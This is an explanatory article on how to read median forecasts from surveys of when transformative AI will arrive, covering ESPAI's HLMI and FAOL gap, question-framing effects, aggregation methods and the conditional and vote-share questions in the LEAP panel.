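# How to interpret median forecasts of transformative AI when survey respondents disagree

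## What AI timeline surveys ask and what their medians mean

AI timeline surveys ask people who work on artificial intelligence, and sometimes forecasters or members of the public, when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually matching or surpassing people at most or all work. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972. Most readers see the results as a single median year.

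The largest of these surveys produced two very different forecast years, so either one alone is incomplete. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

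That is a gap of 69 years between two events that look nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and could not fully explain it, though differences in the wording and in the preceding questions probably contribute. Both years came from the same survey and were calculated the same way. To interpret either one, readers need to know what the respondents were forecasting and how the organisers combined hundreds of forecasts into one date.

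### The events behind the dates

The event most readers care about is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Asking about it directly makes a poor survey question because each respondent would have to decide how much change is enough. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) noted in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that specialists had not agreed on a threshold. They defined it as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, but left the term out of their questionnaire. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do.

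Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, faced a similar difficulty when they polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They thought "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that provoked resistance, and that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would tie the poll to one camp in the field. So they coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and defined it as machine intelligence that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". One expert still objected that nobody could say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what they meant by "most".

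ESPAI kept the name HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the write-up of the first ESPAI, that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The companion question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the 2023 instructions were to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

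High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are both different from transformative AI, which could arrive before or after HLMI. It would arrive before if AI remade the economy while still failing at some tasks, and after if firms and governments took years to start using machines that could do everything. A forecast year for HLMI is therefore fairly indirect evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

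### What one respondent supplies

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the organisers ask in how many years the event will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they ask how likely the event is to have happened by each of three dates. For HLMI in 2023, those dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers assigned each respondent at random, with equal odds, to one framing for the whole survey.

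Take an invented respondent, Ana, who answers in 2023 under the fixed-probabilities framing. She gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2075. These three answers make up her individual forecast. Now put years along the bottom of a chart and probability up the side. Her line starts at zero in 2023, passes 10% in 2030, climbs fastest in the middle of that decade, crosses 50% in 2045, and then flattens as it creeps past 90% in 2075. A line of this sort is a cumulative distribution: for each year it gives the probability that the event has happened by then. It can never fall, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. (In 2023 the organisers threw out 555 answers that broke this rule.)

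Ana supplied only three dots. The organisers fitted a standard formula, the gamma distribution, to each person's dots to draw the rest of the line. Ana's fitted line gives dates that nobody asked her about, such as a 25% chance by about 2036 and a 75% chance by about 2058.

If Ana had been given the other framing and answered consistently, she would have said roughly 18% by 2033, 45% by 2043 and 81% by 2063, which are other points on the same line. The two framings are logically equivalent, but real respondents do not treat them that way.

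Ana's line crosses 50% in 2045, so 2045 is her 50% year. This means she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive before 2045 as it is to arrive later or never, not that she predicts it will arrive in or around 2045. She gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2075.

### Three different medians

Writers on AI timelines use "the median forecast" for at least three different numbers, often without a word on which they mean.

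Sometimes the median is one person's 50% year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the forecaster Eli Lifland "a median AGI timeline of around 2031", which is the middle of his own probability distribution, as 2045 is for Ana.

It can also be the group median, which is the middle answer when everyone's answers to one question are put in order. Müller and Bostrom's headline figure is a group median. Half of their respondents put the 50% year before 2040 and half put it later. The average of the same answers was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise an average much more than a median. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes its group figure as "the median of each forecaster's median prediction", where the first "median" is the group's and the second is each forecaster's own.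 The Forecasting Research Institute also means the middle answer when it reports what "the median expert" believes, a phrase it uses throughout its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) introduced this repeated survey with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy.

ESPAI's 2047 is the year when an averaged group curve reaches 50%, which differs from both of these. The organisers fitted a curve like Ana's to each of 1,714 people's answers on HLMI. They then averaged the probabilities for every future year to produce one curve for the whole group, and found where it crossed 50%. This method is called the mean of distributions. AI Impacts labels the result an "aggregate forecast", and the announcement of the previous round, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), described that round's result as "a complicated aggregate forecast".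 But Grace and colleagues also call 2047 the "median year" when comparing their results with other people's forecasts, so their own wording contributes to the confusion.

The median of respondents' 50% years can differ from the year in which their average probability reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents have 50% years of 2030, 2040 and 2100, so the group median is 2040. If they give the event an 85%, 50% and 3% chance of having happened by 2040, the average is 46%. By 2045 their probabilities are 92%, 60% and 4%, which average 52%. The averaged curve therefore crosses 50% in about 2043, roughly three years after the group median. The difference is small here but can be large when opinions are distributed differently. Which method suits which purpose is a general question about combining forecasts.

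The 2047 date means that respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by that year. The averaged curve doesn't show how many respondents expect HLMI by then, so it can't support the claim that "half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047."

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A median should be reported with a measure of spread, usually the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 10%, and the interquartile range was 1% to 25%. So about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less, and about another quarter put it at 25% or more.

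Other ranges look the same but mean something else. In ESPAI's charts of AI milestones, a bar runs from the year in which the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%. This bar combines each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. The shaded band around the ESPAI curve is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to any convergence of views.

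Within-person uncertainty is how widely one respondent spreads probability over the possible outcomes, and between-person disagreement is how much respondents' forecasts differ. A group whose members are very uncertain but almost all agree can produce the same median forecast as a group whose members are each nearly certain but disagree widely.

Suppose a survey has two respondents, Ben and Clara, who both give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050, and 90% by 2095. They are both very unsure when it will arrive, but they don't disagree with each other. The survey's median is 2050, which describes both of their views well.

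If Ben and Clara instead disagree sharply, the midpoint of their 50% years can still be 2050. Ben might give the event a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2033, while Clara gives it 10% by 2065, 50% by 2070 and 90% by 2077. Ben is then nearly certain that the event will happen long before 2050, and Clara is nearly certain that it will not have happened by then. Averaging their curves does not solve the problem. The averaged curve rises to about 50% in the mid-2030s and stays close to it until the early 2060s, so a slight change in either person's answers could move the year it crosses 50% by decades.

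A reader can't tell from the number 2050 which of these two cases produced it, but they call for different responses. If Ben and Clara share the same wide uncertainty, it makes sense to plan for a wide range of dates, and having them talk to each other would achieve little. If they are confident and far apart, at least one of them is badly wrong, and it becomes worth finding out what each of them knows or assumes.

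Real groups have both kinds of spread, and a survey can measure them separately if it collects more than one number per person. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for forecasts of economic growth, employment and inequality. It surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The differences between these groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one.

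### The main surveys

The table lists the surveys that come up most often in discussions of AI timelines. The LEAP row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its organisers asked about a panel's later judgment of the event instead of the event itself, and the year shown applies only if the panel reaches that judgment before 2100.

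| Survey | When | Sample | Event | Headline year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (history) | 2012–13 | 170 people from four expert groups | Machines can do most human professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | Group median |
| ESPAI 2016, Grace and colleagues (history) | May–June 2016 | 352 authors at two machine learning conferences | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2138 | Averaged curve |
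| Zhang and colleagues (history) | Mostly autumn 2019 | 296 authors at the same two conferences | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | 2060 | Curve built from median parameters |
| ESPAI 2022, Grace and colleagues (history) | June–August 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 | Averaged curve |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues (history) | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 | Averaged curve |
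| LEAP wave 8, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts from the LEAP panel | Most panelists agree that AGI, covering non-physical work, exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Group median |

The rows above the last one show what researchers believed at the time, and even the 2023 answers are three years old, a long time in this field. Some results are also based on fewer responses than the sample sizes suggest. The organisers gave each person only part of the questionnaire, so the FAOL year for 2016 is based on 97 responses and the one for 2022 on 202.

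It is tempting to read down the column of years as a trend. Mostly that does not work, since the events differ and so do the calculations. Zhang and colleagues' respondents and those of ESPAI 2022 both arrive at 2060, for instance, although the first group was forecasting the easier event. (Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define each person's curve, where ESPAI averages the curves themselves. On their data the two methods gave almost the same 50% year.)

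The three ESPAI rounds can be compared because the organisers kept the questions nearly identical and combined the answers in the same way. The HLMI year moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. The FAOL year moved later in 2022 and earlier in 2023. It was 77 years after the HLMI year in the 2016 round, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023.

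## How question wording changes the forecast year

In every round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the 50% year for full automation of labor (FAOL) has been more than sixty years later than the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

The organisers expected wording to matter, so they gave different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups. Two of these comparisons directly concern the forecast year. One compares questions about tasks with questions about occupations. The other compares asking how likely an event is by a given year with asking in what year it reaches a given probability.

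### Tasks against occupations

The 2023 results were 2047 for HLMI, from 1,714 usable answers, and 2116 for FAOL, from 774. AI Impacts says that some participants answered about HLMI and others about FAOL. The questionnaire from the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), is consistent with this, because the HLMI page and both versions of the occupations page are headed "1 of 7", which implies that each respondent saw only one of them. So it appears that nobody gave dates for both events, and the survey can't show whether any one person would have put FAOL decades after HLMI.

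The organisers drew the HLMI and FAOL groups at random, so differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the forecasts. Researchers' backgrounds do go with different forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If the organisers had put the HLMI question mostly to those people and the FAOL question mostly to the rest, part of the gap would have come from the choice of people. A random draw gives each group about the same share of people who studied in Asia and of every other kind of person, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. Some imbalance remains by luck, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and these groups had hundreds of members.

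Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers from 2023. Among people who gave a year for each probability, about 85% of those who answered about HLMI put the year with a 50% chance no more than 50 years away, while half of those who answered about FAOL put it at least 70 years away. Skipped questions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, but over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it.

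The gap between the two forecasts also widens at higher probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curves reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. At 50% they were 69 years apart. By Adamczewski's calculation, they reached 80% in 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL, 733 years apart.

Random assignment shows that the FAOL page produces later dates than the HLMI page, but the pages differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

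### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The two ways of answering are easier to compare, because the event and its definition stay the same. In 2023, 875 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the fixed-probabilities framing, where they gave a year for each probability, and 837 in the fixed-years framing, where they gave a probability for each year. Grace and colleagues averaged each group's curves separately. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group.

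Counted from 2023, the two framings give forecasts of 2040 and 2057. The published year, 2047, combines the answers from both groups. If the organisers had used only one framing, they would have published a date seven years earlier or ten years later, with the same pool of experts and the same definition.

The effect of question wording appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table gives median answers for two survey rounds, taken from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 data.

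| Round and event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10 years, 20 years and the last date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (40 years) |
| 2016, FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% (50 years) |
| 2023, HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (40 years) |
| 2023, FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (50 years) |

(The last date for HLMI was 40 years instead of 50 because of a typing error in 2016, which the organisers kept so that later rounds would match.)

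In 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years.

For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point at 40 years and the 50% point at 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the 10% that the fixed-years group gave for that date. Comparing only the 50% chance at 70 years with the 10% chance at 50 years would not show this disagreement, because both can be true. Most people in the fixed-years group also gave FAOL less than a 50% chance by the last date on their page, so their 50% years come from extending a fitted curve beyond that date. The 2116 figure therefore depends more on the curve fitting than the 2047 figure does.

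The same effect appeared in every ESPAI round, both for HLMI and for most individual tasks and occupations. AI Impacts had already seen it when testing the questions on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. It appears even for a familiar occupation like retail salesperson. In 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave that occupation a 50% chance of being automatable within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% within 20 years.

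Zhang and colleagues also randomised the framing in their 2019 survey, which used an easier definition of human-level AI. They report that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, but their regression used the logarithm of the forecast, so the coefficient implies a reduction of about 43%. They also caution that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with three rounds of ESPAI and suggests that the effect doesn't depend on ESPAI's definition.

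Nobody has established why the two framings produce different forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues left the question to future research. One possibility is that asking when an event will reach a 90% chance suggests that it will happen eventually. A respondent who doubts this can enter 0% in the fixed-years framing, but has to write "never" in the fixed-probabilities framing. Another possibility is that people who see 10, 20 and 40 years together give a low probability for the first to leave room for higher ones later. Both explanations are guesses, and ESPAI's design can't distinguish between them.

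Changes between survey rounds are still meaningful. Grace and colleagues kept the wording constant by comparing the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023, and the forecast for HLMI still moved about 12 years closer. Even the framing that produces later forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both framings combined in 2022. A reader can be much more confident in the shift toward earlier dates than in 2047 as the new forecast year.

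### Why the occupations question produces later dates

Grace and colleagues suggest that people may see high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as less closely connected than they look. They point to two other differences between the survey pages.

Part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts may come from an instruction that appeared only on the HLMI page, which told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone answering about FAOL could allow for a war, an economic collapse or a ban on research, and would reasonably give later dates. (Conditions of this kind also affect how far a forecast applies to the real world.) But there is a limit to how much the instruction can explain. In the 2023 fixed-years groups, the median chances were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. If both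 groups had the same event in mind, and a disruption would rule it out completely, respondents would have to see an 80% chance of such a disruption within 50 years to get from 50% down to 10%. If automation could still happen despite the disruption, that figure would have to be higher.

The answers about other jobs don't fit such a gloomy outlook. The people who answered about FAOL weren't told to assume that science would continue, yet in the fixed-years framing they gave retail salespeople a median 50% chance of being automatable within 20 years and 90% within 50. They evidently expected decades of further progress. The instruction may account for some of the gap, but probably not much of it.

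The other difference is that FAOL comes after a series of questions about particular occupations. Respondents first gave dates for when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that too. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the same order, so the organisers have used this sequence since the first round.

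These questions could produce later dates in two ways. First, they give respondents earlier answers to build on, and someone who has just put the last job 100 years away can't sensibly put the automation of all jobs before it. Second, they bring particular hard jobs to mind, which the phrase "every task" may not do. The 2016 medians fit this account. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the 50% point was 10 years away for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons, 50 for AI researchers and 100 for the last occupation. For FAOL it was 90 years, close to the answer respondents had just given for the last job. For HLMI it was 40 years, among respondents who had seen none of these questions.

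The jobs that respondents named may also affect their forecasts. In 2023, the most common choices for the last occupation to be automated were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Many respondents therefore picked work much like their own. They know in detail what makes that work difficult, which could lead them to expect its automation to take a long time.

However, thinking about the last job can't fully explain the late dates, because respondents gave their dates for AI researchers before they reached the question about the last job. In 2016 the median for that one occupation was ten years later than the median for HLMI, even though one job can't sensibly take longer to automate than every task. In 2023 the averaged forecast for AI researchers was again later than the one for HLMI. Something else about the occupations page was also producing late dates.

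The remaining explanation is a difference in meaning between "task" and "occupation", but it works only if respondents read the definitions loosely. They might picture a task as a short, self-contained piece of work, such as summarising a document or reading a scan, and an occupation as many such tasks plus the judgement needed to combine them. Machines could then master the tasks long before the occupation. Read literally, however, HLMI covers every task, including deciding what to do next. The literal wording, if anything, favours an earlier date for FAOL, because HLMI has to exist while FAOL requires only that machines "could be built". Loose reading is quite likely in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. The name "full automation of labor" may encourage it, since it suggests that machines have actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

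The job questions and a loose reading of "occupation" seem the most convincing explanations, but ESPAI always presents them together. An organiser could separate them by adding two random groups, one answering about FAOL without the job questions first and the other answering about HLMI after the full set. If FAOL forecasts stayed late without the job questions, the idea of an occupation would be responsible. If HLMI forecasts moved decades later after questions about jobs such as surgeon and AI researcher, the job questions would be responsible. The organisers have kept the pages nearly identical in each round, so repeating the survey has not separated the two causes.

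### Other ways of asking

The organisers also estimated a date indirectly, by asking some respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But it is only weak evidence that HLMI is the more trustworthy question, because half of the projections would still be short of human level after 19 years, and HLMI requires machines to do everything.

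Some changes of wording make little or no difference. In 2023 the organisers asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of them an extra example, about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable. Three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment also gave fairly similar results, with medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% was for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way, yet the median for that broader question was 5%.

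Wording can have much larger effects on the general public's answers. Grace and colleagues cite *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), in which Karger and others asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some gave percentages. Others gave odds in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of other unlikely events as examples, and their estimates were lower by a factor of close to a million.

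This says less about timelines than it might seem to, because eliciting very small probabilities is a separate problem. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand and someone who believes it is one in a million may both write "1%" if the form wants a percentage, since few people think in small fractions of a percent. A 50% year depends on probabilities in the middle of the scale, where the difficulty hardly arises. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents' quantitative training may protect them to some extent. They also found that people who had thought more about AI's risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher chance, when inexperience with small probabilities would have led one to expect a lower chance. (People who are already worried may of course think about the subject more.)

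The same problem affects a comparison within ESPAI. AI Impacts pointed out that in 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. Much of that difference may come from how people write down numbers near zero. The gap in years, 40 for HLMI and 90 for FAOL, is smaller but more reliable.

### Whether respondents have a view before they answer

The effect of wording has two possible explanations. Researchers may already have an opinion about when AI will match people, and the wording shifts their answers in the same direction. Or most researchers may have no settled opinion and work out a date when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question leads them to a different date.

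Question wording may distort an opinion that researchers already hold, or researchers may form an opinion only when asked. In the first case, better questions could get closer to the real opinion, and averaging several wordings might cancel some of the error. In the second, no wording gives an undistorted answer. A median would still describe how researchers respond to a particular question, but an average across wordings would not reveal a belief they already held. Adamczewski acknowledges this in a footnote, writing that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He combines the answers anyway, arguing that readers need a usable result. Whether a headline should merge HLMI and FAOL is partly a question of how to report results, and answering it doesn't settle what respondents believe.

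The two readings predict different patterns in individuals' answers. If people have stable views, someone who expects HLMI sooner than most colleagues should also expect FAOL sooner than most, and should give roughly the same date when asked the same question again. The wording could distort answers equally whether or not people have thought hard about the subject. If people have no stable views, their rank among colleagues should change with the wording, and their answers should drift when they are asked again. Wording should also have less effect on the few who had worked out a date beforehand.

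ESPAI's group figures can't show whether respondents have stable views that the FAOL page pushes later or make up their answers on the spot. Dev, Elsa and Femi, three hypothetical respondents, might put the 50% year for HLMI at 2035, 2045 and 2060. If their views are stable, they might answer 2100, 2115 and 2130 for FAOL, in the same order. If they make up their answers, Dev might say 2130, Elsa 2100 and Femi 2115. Either way, the medians are 2045 for HLMI and 2115 for FAOL. The gap has recurred in three rounds, but this doesn't rule out made-up answers, because people with no settled view would also tend to react to the same page in the same way.

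Other evidence is mixed on whether respondents already have a date before they are asked. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive, so the rest probably didn't have a precise date in mind. But researchers who studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who studied in North America in all three rounds, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019. Background would make no difference if answers depended only on the question. Many researchers probably have a general sense that advanced AI is near or far, but no particular year until they have to give one.

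Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this on individuals. In 2019 they resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey, and 49 answered the same HLMI question in the same framing. Among the 27 in the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time to a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, which is almost no change after allowing for the three years that had passed. Among the 22 in the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, although the 40-year date was now three years later. So one framing suggests that opinion barely changed, and the other that it became much more cautious. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and a median can stay the same while individual answers change. Because each person's wording stayed the same, the study also tested stability over time rather than the effect of wording.

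A proper test of whether question wording distorts stable views would ask the same people about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), several weeks apart, with half of them answering the HLMI question first. It would also need a comparison group that answered the same question twice, because a weak link between people's HLMI and FAOL answers might show only that their answers change from month to month. If the comparison group gave similar answers both times, and people who gave earlier dates than others for one event also did so for the other, that would support the idea that people have stable views which the wording distorts. If the comparison group's answers were inconsistent, there would be little stable opinion for the wording to distort.

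Asking each respondent for both dates in one sitting would test whether they see the two events as different. Respondents would notice that they were about to date the automation of all jobs decades after machines could do every task, and they would have to defend the gap or close it. Keeping the gap and giving reasons would show that they do see a difference. If they closed it, the year they settled on would be informative, especially if it depended on which event they had dated first.

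## Forecasts that depend on a condition or on other people's votes

Surveys sometimes have respondents forecast a date assuming that something else happens, or predict how a panel will vote. Readers who miss this will mistake the answer for a direct forecast about AI.

In its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It did not ask how likely a disruption was, so their answers can't be used to work out when they expected HLMI without that assumption. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a question in 2026 that does allow this calculation, at least roughly.

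### LEAP's forecast of artificial general intelligence

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The technology research site AIMultiple reports a sample of 205 experts and 52 superforecasters.

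To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A footnote in the institute's post defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best human at the great majority of non-physical tasks. Each definition excludes some systems that the other admits. A system that beat nine lawyers in ten but lost to the best lawyer could count as AGI under the main definition but not under the footnote's. A system that beat everyone but cost twenty times as much as a person would satisfy only the footnote's, and so would one that failed in a single small occupation. The post ties the 80%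 figure to the main definition, so that definition belongs with these dates. Both definitions leave out physical work, which HLMI includes, so LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are dates for different events.

### Removing the condition

The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Someone who read only the heading would think that experts put the chance by 2050 at 50%. The chance they gave is lower, because they also gave a 20% chance that most panellists will not agree before 2100.

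The unconditional forecast for 2050 is the chance that the condition holds times the chance of the event if it does, which is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The 20% chance that the condition fails adds nothing, because a panel that hasn't agreed by 2100 can't have agreed by 2050.

| By | Chance if most panellists agree before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
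| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance is given as 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 62.5% halfway, in about 2057.

The 75% date moves much further. An unconditional chance of 75% requires a conditional chance of 93.75%. A straight line from 2065 to 2100 reaches that level in about 2091, 26 years after the conditional date. The real curve probably rises faster at first and then flattens, so 2091 is likely too late, and 2057 may be slightly late as well. Someone who used 2065 to plan for a late arrival of AGI would be planning around a date that is much too early.

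All of these figures are only illustrative, because the calculation multiplies one median by another. The person with the middle answer to one question need not have the middle answer to the other. Take three invented respondents:

| | Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if they do | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Hugo | 80% | 90% | 72% |
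| Iris | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The first two medians are the same as LEAP's, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three people's own overall chances is 20%. If Gina and Iris swapped their answers in the middle column, the first two medians would stay the same, but the overall median would rise to 47.5%.

The error is probably smaller in the real panel, because people who are surer that AGI will arrive this century probably also tend to expect it sooner. If both answers ranked the respondents in the same order, the correct figure would be exactly 40%. The institute could calculate it by multiplying each respondent's two answers and then taking the median of the products.

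The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 are similarly hard to interpret because they may come from three different experts. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's 25% or 75% figure for "the median expert" is the middle one of all the experts' answers at that level. The range from 2039 to 2065 gives an idea of how unsure a typical expert is, but it doesn't show how far the experts disagree with one another.

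### The 23% chance of rapid progress

A LEAP question from the summer of 2025 caused more trouble, because its answers were not probabilities of the event in the headline. Murphy and colleagues gave respondents three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, at reasonable cost and with reasonable reliability:

- Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes respectable short stories but not novels.
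- Under moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and draft novels that mainstream publishers would release after normal editing.
- Under rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, it can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and it can compress years of research into months or less.

The report, first released on 10 November 2025, said the average expert gave "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and 28% for the slow one. The median for the rapid scenario was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 10% to 30%. The institute's forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally gave 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario, without saying that the scenario only had to be the closest match of the three.

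But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute plans to have the panel, or a similar one, vote on the three scenarios in December 2030, and respondents were supposed to predict each scenario's share of the vote.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may well be 80% or 90%, so the predicted vote share shouldn't be read as the probability of winning.

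In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal found that the report had mixed up three questions. The survey asked what share of panellists would pick "rapid". A footnote in the report described the answers as the probability that panellists would choose it, and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

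### One person, three correct answers

Suppose Jonas, another invented respondent, thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, he expects 70% of panellists to pick "rapid" and sees a 90% chance that it will be the most common choice. If it isn't, he expects 25% to pick "rapid", since people judge the pace of progress differently, and sees a 10% chance that it will be the most common choice.

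| Question | Calculation | Jonas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Stated directly | 10% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% | 18% |
| What share of panellists will pick "rapid"? | 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 25% | 29.5% |

All three answers are correct and come from the same beliefs. If the institute published his answer to the third question as his probability of rapid progress, the published figure would be nearly three times his actual estimate.

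Jonas's best answer is the weighted average, 29.5%, because the institute scores questions of this type by squared error. If it penalised errors in proportion to their size, his best answer would be 25%, the share he expects in the more likely case. As titotal points out, few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

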